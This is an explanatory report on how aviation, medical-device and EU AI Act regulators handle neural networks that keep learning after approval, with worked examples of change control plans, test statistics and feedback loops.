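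The FAA has deferred learning AI without banning it. It calls assurance methods for such systems a lower priority and expects them to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until after July 2027. It thought internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years for highly critical uses of learned AI, which does not change in service. It put learning AI later because systems that keep changing in service are so hard to assure that more research is needed first. Such a system may adapt in ways that worsen its performance, or learn from anomalous or inaccurate data.

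Learning controllers might first be approved on small drones or experimental aircraft, because the FAA wants developers to gain experience where failure would do less harm. It suggests that Level D assurance may be enough for a system that could cause a small uncrewed aircraft to lose control, whereas the same failure in an airliner would call for Level A. However, a controller's record on a small drone would provide little evidence of how it would handle a damaged airliner.

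The FAA also plans research on run-time assurance, and asks why a secondary system that can guarantee safe performance should be kept as a backup instead of being used as the primary system. A reasonable answer is that the network flies an undamaged aircraft better than the backup does. If the aircraft is badly damaged, the backup may not be able to guarantee safe performance at all.

### Europe's proposed rules

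In its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, EASA introduced "learning assurance". This means planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the result meets its requirements and works on new data. These steps suit a network that has finished learning, but an online learning network can make a new error after the last check because it keeps changing.

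The paper also limits how critical a learned component may be. At first, EASA will accept supervised learning (training on examples labelled with the right answer) only at Level C or below. For unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled data), the limit is Level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience and because there is not yet an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives. The computer that ran the F-15's networks was at Level B, so even a frozen version of those networks would exceed the limit.

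In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, quotes EASA as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Instead, developers would retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process, while operators watched for changes in performance. EASA presented the exclusion as a deliberate boundary for the present stage, so it may relax the rule later.

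The proposal had not become law by September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. A developer with a learning controller therefore faces no final ban but has no approved route to certification.

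In June, EASA (2026) released a third version of its concept paper for comment, extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and "Level 3" systems, in which the human user may be far away or absent. Neither addition by itself allows a network to learn in flight. A reinforcement-learning program can train in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights, unlike the Citation controller, which learned in the air. EASA's Levels 1 to 3 describe how much authority a system has, so a Level 3 system could also have frozen weights.

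EASA's proposed exclusion applies regardless of how easily people can understand a network. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their processing. By that test, the F-15's 23 weights, each with a known purpose, would do better than a frozen image network with millions. Yet of the two, only the image network has a possible route to approval under EASA's proposal.

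### The industry standard

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for detailed methods. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write one for machine learning, which will be called ARP6983/ED-324. According to an extract from the committee's first report, published by GlobalSpec (2021), online learning systems are within its remit, but the committee will not consider them until the standard is out.

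The draft standard allows only supervised offline learning, up to Level C. In slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the SAE International and EUROCAE committee said it excluded online learning to limit risk. It also said that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Engineers can judge this for one set of weights, but for an online learning network the judgment would have to hold for every set the network might learn.

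SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot on the standard and were aiming to publish it in June 2026. The target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is now 31 December 2026. The committee also plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, but none of its listed planned documents is specifically about online learning. An agreed method for certifying online learning networks is therefore probably years away, even if the main standard appears on time.

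### Approving future changes to medical devices

Medical software raises a related problem, though it usually changes more slowly. A program that reads X-rays may improve as its maker retrains it on more images, but requiring a new application for every version would delay the improvements. In December 2022, Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer can make the changes in an approved plan without applying again, provided that the device keeps its intended use.

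The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, first issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. A description of the modifications. The manufacturer lists the planned changes and explains whether people or the software will put them into effect, and whether every device will change in the same way.
2. A modification protocol. This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update, including the results that a new version must achieve.
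3. An impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews all three parts together with the original device. Suppose a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays catches 90 per cent of cases and clears 85 per cent of patients without the condition (these figures are invented). The manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan describes retraining the program on images from them. The protocol requires a test on 300 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 600 that do not, none of them used in training. A new version must catch at least 270 cases and clear at least 510 of the others. The impact assessment lists the risk that retraining might make the program worse at reading images from older scanners, so the test must include images from both kinds,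 with a separate pass mark for each.

A year later, a retrained version catches 279 collapsed lungs, clears 516 of the patients without one and passes on both kinds of scanner. The manufacturer can release it and tell the hospitals what has changed. Another version catches 285 collapsed lungs but clears only 480 of the other patients, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A third version also looks for tumours. That gives the device a new purpose, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application however well the program performs.

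The plan's reliability depends on its tests, which an inadequate version may pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the manufacturer tries 20, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. A careful protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test images.

The FDA's guidance lets manufacturers propose changes that the software makes automatically, so continuous learning without human release is possible in principle. But the FDA wrote in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had allowed until then typically had "locked" algorithms. It has since cleared at least one device that adapts by itself, the iLet insulin pump, in May 2023. The pump starts with only the user's body weight and adjusts its dosing as glucose readings come in, without a doctor approving each adjustment.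 However, its algorithm is not a neural network, and adapting to one person's need for one drug is a much narrower task than learning to fly a damaged aircraft. No well-known FDA authorisation covers a neural network that keeps changing its weights without human release.

A UK commission recommended a more gradual system in September 2026. *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (Yesil, 2026) explains that medical AI would first receive provisional "L-plates", like those on a British learner driver's car, and would have to prove its safety in clinical use under strict limits. Authorisation would come in stages, and monitoring would continue throughout the product's use. Yesil, a doctor who works on medical AI, objects that this would shift much of the work to hospitals that lack the staff and computer systems for it. The scheme would give regulators evidence from real patients, but results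 from one version of a program would still be less informative about the next. These are only recommendations, so existing UK rules still apply.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that serve as safety components of products. Before selling such a system, the provider must check it against those requirements in a conformity assessment, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

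Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn after sale, a change in the system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will continue to meet the requirements. The Act therefore permits online learning in principle, on much the same condition as the FDA's plans.

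It is hard to decide how exact the description must be. In the earlier example of a network with one adjustable weight, a provider could state in advance that the weight will stay between 0 and 1.2, and use a verifier to prove that the output never exceeds 6 for any weight in that range. The shorter description "The network will learn whatever reduces the error" would also cover the future changes, but would give an assessor nothing to check. Limits on each of the F-15's 23 weights would fall between the two, because they would bound the network's output but not show that every combination of weights was safe to fly.

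Article 15 of the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it later learns from. Suppose that two groups of 100 patients each contain ten people with a disease. A program sends 80 patients from the first group for a scan and only 20 from the second, and the scans find eight cases in the first group and two in the second. If the program counts everyone without a scan as healthy, it will learn that the disease is four times as common in the first group and may send even more of that group for scans. Providers could reduce this risk by scanning a random sample of both groups. A flight controller also has a feedback loop, because its corrections alter the motion from which it learns, but pilots can't test random corrections as freely.

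The EU AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. Under Article 108, the authorities who write EU aviation rules must take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. That section includes the clause on feedback loops but not the allowance for changes determined in advance, which is in Section 5. EASA can therefore prohibit online learning in aircraft even though the Act allows it elsewhere.

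The dates for the Act's high-risk requirements have moved. As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied them from August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the Parliament and the Council both backed the new dates in their negotiating positions. The amending law, known in English as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also changes the EU's basic aviation regulation. Its Lithuanian text, *Bendrasis skaitmeninės srities dokumentų rinkinys dėl dirbtinio intelekto* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), is dated 18 June. On the later timetable, no provider has yet had to apply the clauses on learning systems.

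### What each approach gives up

The authorities have three ways to deal with a network that could change after approval. They can combine the first two, as EASA proposes.

| Approach | Where authorities use or propose it | What they approve | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the network | Proposed European aviation rules and the draft industry standard | One set of weights | Learning during operation |
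| Re-approve each change | Learned AI in US aviation | Each new set of weights | Speed |
| Approve a range of changes | US medical devices and the EU AI Act | The planned changes, with tests or limits | Official review of each version before use |

Freezing a network does little harm if its task changes slowly. A network that recognises other aircraft in camera images will probably work about as well next month as it does today, and the developer can improve it on the ground. Freezing is a much bigger problem for a pilot whose stabilator has just jammed. Retraining after landing would come too late, so a frozen network can help only with kinds of damage that its training prepared it for.

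Re-approval lets engineers examine every version, but the old version stays in use while they do. If testing and review take three months, a known weakness stays in service that long unless the operator switches the network off. A network that learns in flight changes faster than engineers can re-approve it.

Of the three approaches, only approving a range could allow an online learning network, but the medical version requires time to test an update before anyone uses it. The F-15's networks could change 80 times a second, so they could make 4,800 more changes during a one-minute test. The developer would need a proof covering the whole range, or a monitor fast enough to catch a bad change, and both have the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

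A range of gains that is safe for a healthy aircraft may also be too narrow for a severely damaged one, as in the simple model used for run-time assurance. Approving a wider range would help in the worst emergencies, but would make the safety of every healthy flight depend on whatever controls when the higher gains are allowed.

A network's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. Suppose a controller compares each command with the aircraft's response. After damage, a command of 1 produces a response of only 0.5, so the controller doubles later commands. It stores this correction in its working memory and adapts to the damage without changing any weights. Engineers can train a network with working memory to do this, then freeze its weights. A rule based only on the weights would put that network in the same class as an ordinary image detector, even though its response to the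 next command depends on what happened earlier in the flight. The draft standard covers only "non-adaptive" machine learning, so certifiers will have to decide whether that word refers to the weights or to the behaviour.

### Whether any authority has certified one

No authority is known to have certified an online learning neural network for a safety-critical civil use. The clearest statement about aviation dates from 2008, when Jacklin wrote that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for the national airspace, with or without a neural network.

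More recent documents indirectly support the same conclusion. In 2024, the FAA still classed the assurance of learning systems as a research topic. EASA's proposal excludes these systems, and the industry committee has not begun work on a standard for them. This doesn't prove that no authority has made an exception, but it would be surprising if all three had left out a certified learning controller.

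Aviation has accepted some results of machine learning. The FAA gives the example of ACAS X, the newer generation of the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Its designers used machine learning to develop its risk models. That learning took place before the system entered service.

The F-15, the F/A-18 and the Citation flew with learning controllers as research aircraft, so no authority had to find the controllers safe for routine civil use. Jacklin observes that military users might tolerate occasional failures in restricted airspace that would be unacceptable in a commercial aircraft.

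A company could still apply for the first approval. The FAA handles unusual technology through issue papers, which set out the questions for a single project, and can then write special conditions for that project. But the applicant would have to both propose a method for assuring the learning and supply the evidence.
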